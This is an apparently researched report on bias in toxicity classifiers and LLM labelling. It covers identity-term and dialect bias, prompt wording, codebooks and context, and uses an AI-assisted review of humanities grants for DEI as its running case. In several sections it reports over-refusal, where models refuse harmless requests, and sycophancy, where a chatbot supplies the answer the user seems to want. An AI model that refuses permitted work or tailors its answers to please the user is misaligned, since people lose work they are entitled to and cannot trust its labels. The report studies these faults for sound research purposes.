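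Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, documented this shortcut in a real classifier. They worked at Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and trained their model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The cause they proposed was the way people had used certain terms in the training comments:

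| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column was calculated from their figures with Bayes' rule, using the share of comments in their test set that were toxic (9.6%). The results are approximate because the published shares are rounded, and they vary widely between terms. "Gay" was a strong signal of toxicity in these comments, while "black", which is also a color, was hardly a signal.

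Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms, enough to bring the toxic share for each term down to the average. In the invented example, this would mean adding 100 harmless comments with the group's name, so that 12 out of 120 are abusive. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short.

To check whether extra text alone would help, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia. They then tested all the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything". The total difference in false positive rates between terms fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The two sets were the same size and came from the same source, so this is good evidence that the imbalance caused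 much of the bias in that model. However, more than two-thirds of the difference remained, and a similar fault has persisted in Perspective, which wrongly flagged 508 texts about gay people. GPT-5-mini supplied the labels behind that count. In a comparison with human labels, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that GPT-5-mini called harmless text hateful far more often than it called hateful text harmless, so its errors are unlikely to have inflated the count.

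### Labels that penalize a dialect

Adding harmless examples helps only if labellers reliably recognize harmless text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* lists labellers' biases among the possible sources of unintended bias, along with the mix of people who comment online and the way researchers choose comments for labelling.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a bias in human labels that can occur without identity terms. They studied two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated from vocabulary how closely each tweet resembled African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In both collections, tweets that resembled the dialect more closely were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or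 "abusive".

Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. In the smaller collection, the classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the African American English tweets, at 94% against 88%. This is possible only if the workers had labelled at most about one in eight of the African American English tweets as inoffensive. The false positive rate may understate the problem, since it leaves out any harmless tweets that the workers labelled as offensive.

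Sap and colleagues also ran a labelling experiment in which they showed 1,351 tweets to new groups of workers and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text, 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, workers labelled the same tweets differently depending on what they knew about the speaker.

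A classifier trained on such labels will count ordinary features of a dialect as evidence of abuse. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Searching for identity terms would not find this bias.

### Association, caution and relatedness in language models

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If it wrongly flags a text that names a group, it may have learned to associate the group with hostile talk, or its safety training may have made it overcautious about certain words. The prompt may also have asked such a broad question that flagging the text was a correct answer.

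Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, first checked how many false positives offensive words could explain. From three collections, they took comments that people had judged harmless and separated those containing insults, slurs or profanity from the rest. They then asked GPT-4o to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each comment was toxic. In a sample of 30,000 harmless comments from news sites, the model flagged 49% of those with an offensive term and under 6% of those without one. But offensive terms were rare in harmless comments, so about 70% of the false positives (1,589 of 2,263) contained none.

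Next, Wang and colleagues examined short comments without offensive terms that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B had wrongly flagged. They asked each model who had most likely written a comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated online debate. The researchers then used another model to measure whether a topic was closer in meaning to the description than to the comment. They did the same for comments that the models had correctly not flagged, and compared the two sets.

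Debate, conspiracy and politics were much more prominent in the descriptions of wrongly flagged comments than in the other set, but race was not. For Black people as a topic, the difference between the two sets was close to zero in all three models. Women appeared more than men in the descriptions of flagged comments, but the difference from the other set was generally small. These results are about what the models wrote when asked for a situation, which may not be what produced the toxicity label.

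Wang and colleagues tested the labels more directly by putting a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". A neutral version mentioned only "something" and "someone". The Republican version raised the false positive rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.98% to 2.14%, and that of Llama from 5.56% to 6.62%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose from 0.60% to 0.76%, a difference of eight comments. All three models had lower rates with "a Democrat" than with "a Republican".

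The experiment shows that changing the topic can change the label, though it did so for few comments. None of the introductions was about race or gender. Wang and colleagues also conclude that more advanced models have stronger biased associations, but this is weakly supported. GPT-4 Turbo showed the sharpest pattern in its descriptions, but its false positive rate changed least when the introduction mentioned politics.

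All of these models are now old. Wang and Song found gaps in false positives in four current models, but the gaps came mostly from uneven test sentences. Associations can also make a model too lenient. One of the four, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It did not flag a sentence saying that more immigrants in government "will ruin our country", classifying it as political commentary on immigration.

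Another explanation is caution, and most of the evidence for it comes from refusals. A model trained to reject dangerous requests may also reject harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. An early test for over-refusal, XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), consists of handwritten safe prompts and unsafe counterparts. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts.

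Refusing a request is different from labelling a text, but a model that refuses too often can disrupt a labelling job, which may include a lot of hateful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech so that it was no longer hateful. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic, and when it targeted a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. If the same happened in a labelling job, labels would be missing more often for texts about those groups, and dropping the refusals would skew the sample.

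*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a neutral meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled hateful. Both cited derogatory language that the meme did not contain, and the only apparent trigger was the word "Jewish". The paper suggests that safety training had made the models oversensitive to the word. But they could equally have learned from their training text that "Jewish" often appears near abuse, and one meme is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

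Many of the humanities grants need neither explanation, because Fox's prompt asked whether a grant related to DEI "at all". Discussions of DEI often use words for race, gender, culture and inclusion, so a text with those words is close to the subject in meaning. This closeness also explains the labels for the Boston Pops tapes and the whaling museum better than caution about hateful content does, since neither project contained much that resembled such content.

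This explanation fits the prompt and the published answers, but it remains an inference. A researcher could test it by changing the prompt to ask whether a project promotes a DEI policy. That should remove most false positives caused by relatedness, but those caused by a learned link between a group and abuse, or by an aversion to certain words, could remain.

### Evidence from inside the models

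In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models with publicly available weights, none with more than 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. On XSTest's safe prompts, replacing a sensitive word significantly reduced refusals in seven of the eight models.

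The researchers also looked at a model's internal state just before it began its answer. They compared the state when they added a harm word such as "bomb" to a prompt with the state when they added a neutral word such as "garden" instead. Most harm words shifted the state similarly. When the researchers added part of this shift to one model's state on 256 harmless prompts, refusals rose by about 6 percentage points. The text of the prompts was unchanged, so this is causal evidence that the internal shift affects refusal.

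Zhang and colleagues found the largest effects for sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, and the models differed in how they ranked the other words. These results are therefore not evidence about neutral identity terms. Zhang and colleagues also say they did not test whether safety training creates the shift.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) comes closer to that question. It describes removing the explicitly harmful words from the harmful requests used in safety training. The leftover wording is harmless, but it appeared in training only in requests the model should refuse. In the internal representations of small open models, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to this leftover wording than requests they accepted. The pattern resembles that of the word "gay", which became a warning sign because of the Wikipedia comments it appeared in. However, this closeness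 is only a correlation, and the leftover wording was not a set of identity terms.

Over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of safe requests, may also differ between tasks. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that a single direction in a model's internal state could capture its refusals of harmful requests across tasks. Over-refusals had no such common direction and varied with the task. A model that is too cautious in conversation may therefore not be too cautious when labeling grants, and vice versa.

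Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on ChatGPT or other closed models because the weights are secret. They can change the input and observe the output, or ask the model to explain its output, which gives weaker evidence. When Wang, Yu and colleagues asked GPT models why they had flagged harmless comments, the answers were generic and revealed little about what had led to the flags. ChatGPT's rationales for its labels on the humanities grants likewise may not reflect what caused those labels.

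## Defining the category and wording the prompt

A model computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the question and the text together, so any change in the prompt's wording can change the label.

In his short prompt, Fox asked ChatGPT whether each grant description related "at all" to DEI, without defining DEI. He asked for the answer before the explanation, limited the response to 120 characters, and provided no option for descriptions with too little information to judge. Researchers have tested most of these features one at a time, but on other texts and mostly with other models, so the features may have affected the grant classifications differently.

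### An undefined term and a low threshold

Without a definition, a model uses the meaning of a term that it learned in training. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own official definition of toxic or hateful content. The models averaged 80.3% accuracy with only the category's name and 82.0% with the official definition. The gain may be small because "toxic", unlike "DEI", has a fairly settled everyday meaning.

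The choice between definitions mattered more. When Casanova and colleagues borrowed definitions from other collections, accuracy on comments from Fox News ranged from 61.6% to 78.4%. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group such as a race or religion, the models flagged too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad ones, such as one that covered any disruptive behavior in a game, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, so users could not rely on it to detect a bad one.

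"Relate at all" is an extremely broad criterion. It tests for relevance, which search engine researchers have studied. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that models consistently overrated passages that did not meet a searcher's need, often with high confidence, and that superficial word cues could sway the scores. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which inserting a query's words into a document could lead models to label it relevant.

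ChatGPT's labels fit the pattern, although reviewing a grant is a different task from searching for a document. McMahon observes that ChatGPT frequently answered "Yes" when a description contained general references to "history," "culture," or "identity". Few humanities projects can avoid all three. ChatGPT also labelled a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs as DEI.

Fox's question was also broader than the policy behind it. President Trump's January 2025 order required agencies to identify grantees that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programs, services or activities. A history of the plastics industry does not provide such a program, even if someone might loosely connect it with DEI.

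### Yes, no and no third option

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models and found that they tended to answer "no" to yes/no questions in English. People who answer surveys tend to agree with the statements put to them. If models did the same, a yes/no question would produce too many DEI labels. Braun compared neutral questions, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", with yes/no versions, such as whether the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose the first option in 63% of the neutral questions but answered "yes" to 37% of the yes/no versions.

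Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no". His counts fit a preference for rejecting the statement at least as well, because all five models answered "yes" to "Do you disagree?" more often than their neutral answers implied. Either preference would reduce the number of DEI labels, so the yes/no format is a weak explanation for ChatGPT's many "Yes" answers, although Braun tested only legal texts and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

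Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. McMahon suggested something similar, that ChatGPT had supplied rationales to satisfy Fox. Braun's results do not rule this out, because he sent each question as a separate request and gave no sign of which answer he hoped for. To test for sycophancy directly, a researcher could tell the model in one run that the user wants to cancel grants and in another that the user wants to protect them, then compare the labels.

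There is better evidence that texts labelled together can affect one another's labels. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 short claims in batches of up to 50 and asked whether each was fake news. With one definition, the model labelled every claim in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every claim in the other eight "exclude". When the researchers ran one of the four again, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". This is a reason to start a fresh conversation for each text. Doing so also prevents earlier requests from hinting at a preferred answer, which is a separate problem (sycophancy).

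Fox's format also required a verdict on descriptions that may have been too short to support one. Mamaev and colleagues let three current models answer "indeterminate" when a text lacked a fact that the definition required. On 3,249 texts about possible protests, the models gave that answer for 9% to 63% of the texts, depending on the model and the definition. One definition counts only protests of at least 50 people, but news reports often omit crowd size.

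If the only choices are "yes" and "no", the model still labels such texts, using an unstated rule to choose the label. For one model and definition, changing that rule alone could move the share of texts labelled as protests by up to 63 percentage points. Letting models abstain exposes the problem, though the study did not check whether they abstained on the right texts.

### The label before the reasons

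A language model produces text from left to right, so an explanation that follows a label cannot change it. For this reason, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) treats prompts that ask for the label first and the reasons afterwards like prompts that ask for the label alone, and does not measure their accuracy separately. After writing "Yes.", the model will most likely give a reason for "Yes", even if the label is wrong.

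Asking for the reasons first should therefore help, but experiments have produced mixed results. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning template, but it tested only one puzzle, about a car wash. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared the two orders on five collections of texts. GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it gave the label first, and the order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. He and Brandt found that small models did no better when told to reason step by step than when given a codebook alone.

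The order may matter less for models that reason before they write the visible answer, but it is unclear whether Fox used one.

The 120-character limit leaves room for about twenty words. If the model did no reasoning before answering, the limit could not affect the label, because the rationale comes after "Yes." It would affect the rationale, since twenty words are enough to name a connection with DEI but hardly enough to weigh it against the rest of a project.

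McMahon cites testimony that Fox wanted ChatGPT to bring out reasons for connecting a grant with DEI. A rationale written for that purpose can make a label look carefully considered when it is not. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites earlier research in which features the models never mentioned biased their written reasoning.

Asking for evidence is more useful. When *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* required models to support their labels with evidence, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on two of the five datasets and changed little on the others. If the evidence is a quotation from the description, a reader can also quickly check whether the words appear there and describe what the project will do.

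### How wording changes conclusions

Wrong labels on individual texts can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole collection. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and ran them on 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They checked whether the labels from each model and prompt led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

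"LLM hacking" is when the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose. The name echoes "p-hacking", the practice of trying out analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The risk of an accidental error was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which was barely better than the 53% for random labels.

Deliberate manipulation was easy. Where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. These percentages are high partly because there were many combinations to try, at least 90 per task in the full set. The accidental risk is more relevant to honest users, and it is probably lower for today's models because it fell as models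 became more capable.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the type of prompt hardly mattered. Whether it was brief or detailed, and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation their statistical analysis could explain. But their prompts for a given task used much the same criterion. Mamaev and colleagues varied the criterion, comparing rival published definitions with paraphrases of a single definition.

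| Concept | Labels that changed with a rival definition | Labels that changed with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40–47% | 6–12% |
| Terrorism | 22–41% | 11–14% |
| Hate speech | 3–5% | 1–2% |

Depending on the definition and which of the three models was used, between 5.5% and 72% of the same texts counted as protests. The definition made more difference than the model. The hate speech results look more stable, but the models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of the comments under any definition, which left little room for disagreement. The protest range may also be wide partly because the researchers deliberately included borderline texts. Even so, someone who wants a high or low count of "DEI" grants can probably get it more reliably by changing the definition than by rephrasing the question.

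A prompt can also give the model a role, as ProPublica did when it told a model to act as an investigative journalist. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested political roles in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had six models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented characters, or personas. They kept the personas with the most extreme results and asked the models, in those roles, to decide whether content was harmful.

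Giving the models personas with different politics hardly changed their overall accuracy, but it did change how readily they labelled content as harmful. In larger models, labels from personas on the same political side agreed more closely, and labels from opposing sides diverged more. On a politically targeted task, the models tended to defend their assigned perspective. Civelli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that personas often explain less than 10% of the variation in labels on subjective tasks, so the effect may be modest. Fox assigned no role, so persona effects cannot account for his results. But the study shows that a model's labels can become politically biased even when its overall accuracy hardly changes.

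### From a contested word to testable rules

A codebook replaces a word like "DEI" with questions that two readers could answer from the same description, such as what the project will do, whether it runs a program or studies something, and whether the activity takes up most of the work or a small part of it.

In He and Brandt's codebook for research on political conflict, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. Reports of the three events share most of their words, but the label depends on what the activist did. Grant descriptions pose the same difficulty, since a history of Black nurses and a campaign to hire them use much of the same vocabulary.

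He and Brandt tested how much detail such a codebook needs, scoring models by their average F1 over 15 kinds of event. Four small models averaged 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when the codebook added examples and rules for categories that are easily confused. The full codebook helped less when the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, which are easier to tell apart. In that test, it raised the score from 0.893 to 0.914.

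A codebook also needs a rule for passing mentions. One grant would have aligned humanities courses with students' careers, and its description mentioned "underserved students". McDonald agreed that ChatGPT's rationale for it identified no DEI component. Another reader might have counted that phrase as a DEI component.

Publishing the rules lets other people check them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate published studies, most of which had no public codebook. The researchers had GPT-5.5 draft codebooks from the articles, then checked each part by hand.

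### An illustration with three descriptions

The prompts and descriptions below are invented, and the labels are those that a careful designer would expect, not the output of a model. The vague prompt resembles Fox's:

> Does this project relate at all to DEI? Answer Yes or No, then explain briefly.

The codebook prompt starts from the language of the president's order and spells out what it covers:

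> Decide whether the project below belongs in category A.
>
> Definition: A project belongs in category A if one of its main activities is to run or campaign for a program that aims to increase a group's participation in work, education or public life because that group has been excluded.
>
> Include: hiring targets, recruitment drives and staff training with that aim.
>
> Exclude: research, teaching, translation or preservation about the history or culture of any group; words such as "diverse" or "inclusive" that only describe a subject or an audience; campaigns against such programs.
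>
> Borderline: If a research project also plans to recruit students from an excluded group, exclude it unless recruitment is one of its main activities.
>
> First quote the words that describe what the project will do. Compare them with the rules. Then answer Include, Exclude or Unclear. Answer Unclear if the description gives too little information to apply the rules.

| Description | Vague prompt | Codebook prompt | Reason under the codebook |
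|---|---|---|---|
| "We will use hospital records and interviews to write a history of Black nurses in Chicago." | Yes | Exclude | The project is research on a group's history. |
| "We will persuade Chicago hospitals to set hiring targets for Black nurses and train managers to meet them." | Yes | Include | The project campaigns for a program to increase a group's participation and helps to run it. |
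| "We will hold six workshops on race and nursing for hospital staff in Chicago." | Yes | Unclear | The workshops could teach history or train staff to recruit differently. |

All three descriptions mention race and nursing, so the vague prompt cannot separate them. The codebook prompt separates them by activity and shows that someone needs to read the full workshop application. Critics can also dispute its specific rules. For example, a person who believes that the history should count as DEI can object to the exclusion for research.

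The codebook prompt uses "category A" in place of "DEI" to reduce the influence of whatever the model associates with "DEI". This may not help every model, so a designer should compare the results under both names. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) uses this comparison to check whether a model depends on category names.

### Whether models follow the rules

A model can give the right label without using the codebook's definitions, because the usual meaning of a category's name often leads to the same answer. To test which one models rely on, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved definitions to different names, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the definitions should then label a rally "march". Mistral-7B, a small model, followed the definitions for 11% of protest reports and kept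 the original labels for 56%. Further training on human labels made models more likely to keep the original labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, with little or no gain in following the definitions.

Examples in the prompt had more influence than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the moved definitions, the models followed the new scheme much more often. A codebook's examples should therefore agree with its rules, since a model may follow the examples where the two conflict.

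This is a severe test, because a rally labelled "march" looks like a mistake that a sensible coder would correct. Mamaev and colleagues used realistic changes and newer models, and got better results. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counted picketing by striking workers as protest in its 2021 rules but excluded it in its 2024 rules. All three models changed their label for a report of nurses picketing a hospital. When Gemma 4 switched between including and excluding a text, it moved in the stricter direction 264 times and the other way 10 times.

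Models that follow a definition overall can still mislabel many individual comments. Casanova and colleagues collected the comments that their models had mislabelled when given only the category's name, then added definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. These additions corrected 34.8% of the errors overall, but only 20.8% of those the models had made with more than 90% stated confidence. Most of these models were older than those in Mamaev and colleagues' study.

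Researchers can run some checks before anyone has labelled a text. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation was to the official definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately. Fox could have asked ChatGPT to define DEI in the same way. *Codebook LLMs* offers seven more tests of how models respond to changes in their input, and many of these tests need no reference labels.

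The codebook may also be at fault. Tai and Li cite a codebook for identifying when politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who worked from the published rules reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing down what they decided, and a model has only the written rules.

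Tai and Li read five to ten texts from each major pattern of errors before changing anything. They attribute the error to the model if the written rule clearly supports the reference label, and question the label if the rule clearly supports the model's answer. They rewrite the codebook only where its wording is unclear or contradictory and its existing definition can resolve the problem. On two published codebooks, this method reduced the targeted errors in texts they had not used to plan the changes, though some revisions helped one model and not another.

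### A deliberately broad first pass

A broad prompt can still be the right choice for a first sort if officials then read the full application for every flagged project, because they can remove false positives but will not see the projects that the model failed to flag. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 projects run DEI programs. A broad prompt flags 400 projects, including 49 of the 50, while a narrow one flags 60, including 40 of the 50. With the broad prompt, officials read 340 more applications and find nine more projects that run DEI programs.

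The broad prompt depends on that second reading because 351 of its 400 flags are wrong, a precision of about 12%. The second reader needs more information than the model had, enough time to use it, and the authority to overrule the label. The grant review met none of these conditions, since Fox and Cavanaugh consulted no applications, pressed for speed and rejected McDonald's objections.

A broad first pass is not neutral even if a careful second reading follows it, because projects on Black or Jewish history would face extra scrutiny and delay that a project on the history of bridge-building would not.

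### When people disagree about the category

McDonald and Fox disagreed about whether the documentary on the Colfax Massacre was DEI. A codebook could make a model label the film either way, but a better prompt would not show who was right. Tai and Li set such cases aside as questions of substance, because settling them requires a criterion that the existing definition lacks.

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so their error rates do not cover these disputes. A model's high confidence also does not show that the definition suits the task, because Casanova and colleagues found that confidence was high even when the definition was the wrong one.

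One practical response is to classify the projects under each serious definition and publish the results side by side. Mamaev and colleagues warn that averaging over rival definitions hides how much the labels depend on which definition is chosen. If a project gets the same label under all of them, the dispute does not affect it. For the rest, the officials responsible have to choose a definition and defend it.

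## Deciding how much context the model sees

Even a careful codebook fails when the text leaves out the fact that decides the label. In one social media post, the writer calls smoking 20 "fags" at once insanity. In Britain the word means cigarettes, and in the United States it is a slur for gay men. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found that Perspective's identity attack score for the post was 0.70 higher than the share of human annotators who would have reported it if an LGBTQ person had written it.

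Context-blind classification means labelling text from its words alone, without knowing the speaker, purpose, audience or surrounding document. Any of these can change which label is correct. A slur that is abuse from a stranger may be affectionate between friends who belong to the group. The question "What do you mean by being forced fed?" makes sense only beside the comment it answers, a complaint about Islam in schools. Writers also repeat hateful claims to rebut them, paraphrase song lyrics, and recall insults that someone shouted at them. Some words have a technical sense, as when a dog breeder uses the b-word. In a long document, other pages may show that a flagged sentence describes a side activity.

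### Quotation and rebuttal

Models sometimes misclassify a text even when it contains the information needed to classify it correctly. The sentence "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" clearly rejects the claim it repeats. Gligorić and colleagues gave models such replies, known as counterspeech, without the posts they answered. GPT-4 labelled 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%.

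GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of replies to hate speech and misinformation when it mistook words the writer was only mentioning for words the writer was using, and under 5% of the other replies. Difficult wording could have caused both mistakes, but prompts that taught the distinction also reduced the wrong flags, which suggests that the confusion contributed to them. For texts like these, a designer should improve the instructions before collecting more information about who wrote them.

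### The same slur from two speakers

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted as terms of pride or friendship, are harder to classify because the deciding fact is often missing.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether a post is judged harmful. The researchers made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then inserted each of eight slurs into every template. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had. A classifier given only the text must therefore be wrong about one of the two speakers for most of these posts.

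Dorn and colleagues tested three language models, all now old, with three prompts. The first contained a definition of harm and the post. The second added a sentence stating whether a member or an outsider had written it. The third also included four worked examples with explanations. The table gives F1 scores for finding harmful posts.

| Model | Author | Post alone | Author's group stated | Stated, with worked examples |
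|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Member | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | Member | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Member | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | Outsider | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | Outsider | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | Outsider | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Stating the author's group improved GPT-3.5's classification of posts by both members and outsiders, improved Llama 2's only for outsiders, and worsened Mistral's for outsiders. Llama 2's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 70% of members' harmless posts when it saw the post alone, about 77% when the prompt stated their membership, and about 22% with the worked examples. Llama 2 apparently needed examples of how membership should change the label.

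Without context, the models also relied heavily on which slur a post contained. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' labels. This reliance fell as the prompts included more information.

### A fuller prompt for newer systems

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested newer systems, though none is a current leading model. They used 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. Annotators from the relevant communities had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that a community member had written the post.

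Four of the systems were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard). Perspective was the older baseline. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level. Nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word.

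About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a fuller prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots rather than posts like these.

The longer prompt told the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics, defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", and told it to assume that the post's author belonged to the group. F1 for reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Chance and Chang changed all three things at once, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the author's identity. The annotators had also assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the shorter prompt did not mention this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come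 from asking the models the same question that the annotators had answered.

For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang instead added a sentence to the hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the model became more lenient in general. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13. This leniency raises F1 in a collection where most posts contain reclaimed uses, but it would let more abuse through elsewhere.

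There is less evidence about purpose. Chance and Chang also had five of the systems choose among eight uses of a slur, such as quotation, counterspeech and sarcasm. Adding definitions of the eight uses to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but lowered WildChat's from 28% to 5%. The models had to infer the purpose from the post, so the experiment did not test whether stating it would help. Stating the setting can do harm, as the introductions about a Republican did in Wang, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

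### Real biographies and earlier comments

Platforms rarely have a reliable statement of who an author is, but they do have profile biographies. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 research teams could use these biographies. The teams classified whether Italian and Spanish posts used reclaimed language, first from the text alone and then with the author's biography. Most used trained classifiers.

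The results include 24 direct comparisons with and without biographies, each between runs by the same team or versions of the organizers' baseline. Adding the biography lowered F1 in 15 of them. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. One team that prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.01 in Italian and lost 0.01 in Spanish.

The teams with large losses blamed biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't indicate whether the author belongs to the group and make the useful signals in the post harder to pick out. In Italian, biographies also had little to add, because a classifier could often succeed from the word alone. Some slurs appeared only in reclaimed uses, while "trans" was almost always in the non-reclaimed category.

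Adding earlier comments from the conversation has had equally uneven results. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained models on 7,388 English and Danish replies. Their best model averaged an F1 of 82% when given the comment being answered and 81.6% without it. By contrast, *Context Matters* (2025) reports that information from the surrounding conversation greatly improved detection of abusive replies. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites gains of 2 to 6 points from article titles, usernames or earlier comments, but also studies in which generic context made no difference or made results worse.

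An average over thousands of comments can hide a large benefit from context for the few that cannot be understood without it. It is therefore more useful to measure the effect on those comments separately, and to supply only the information needed to apply the codebook.

### When members of a community disagree

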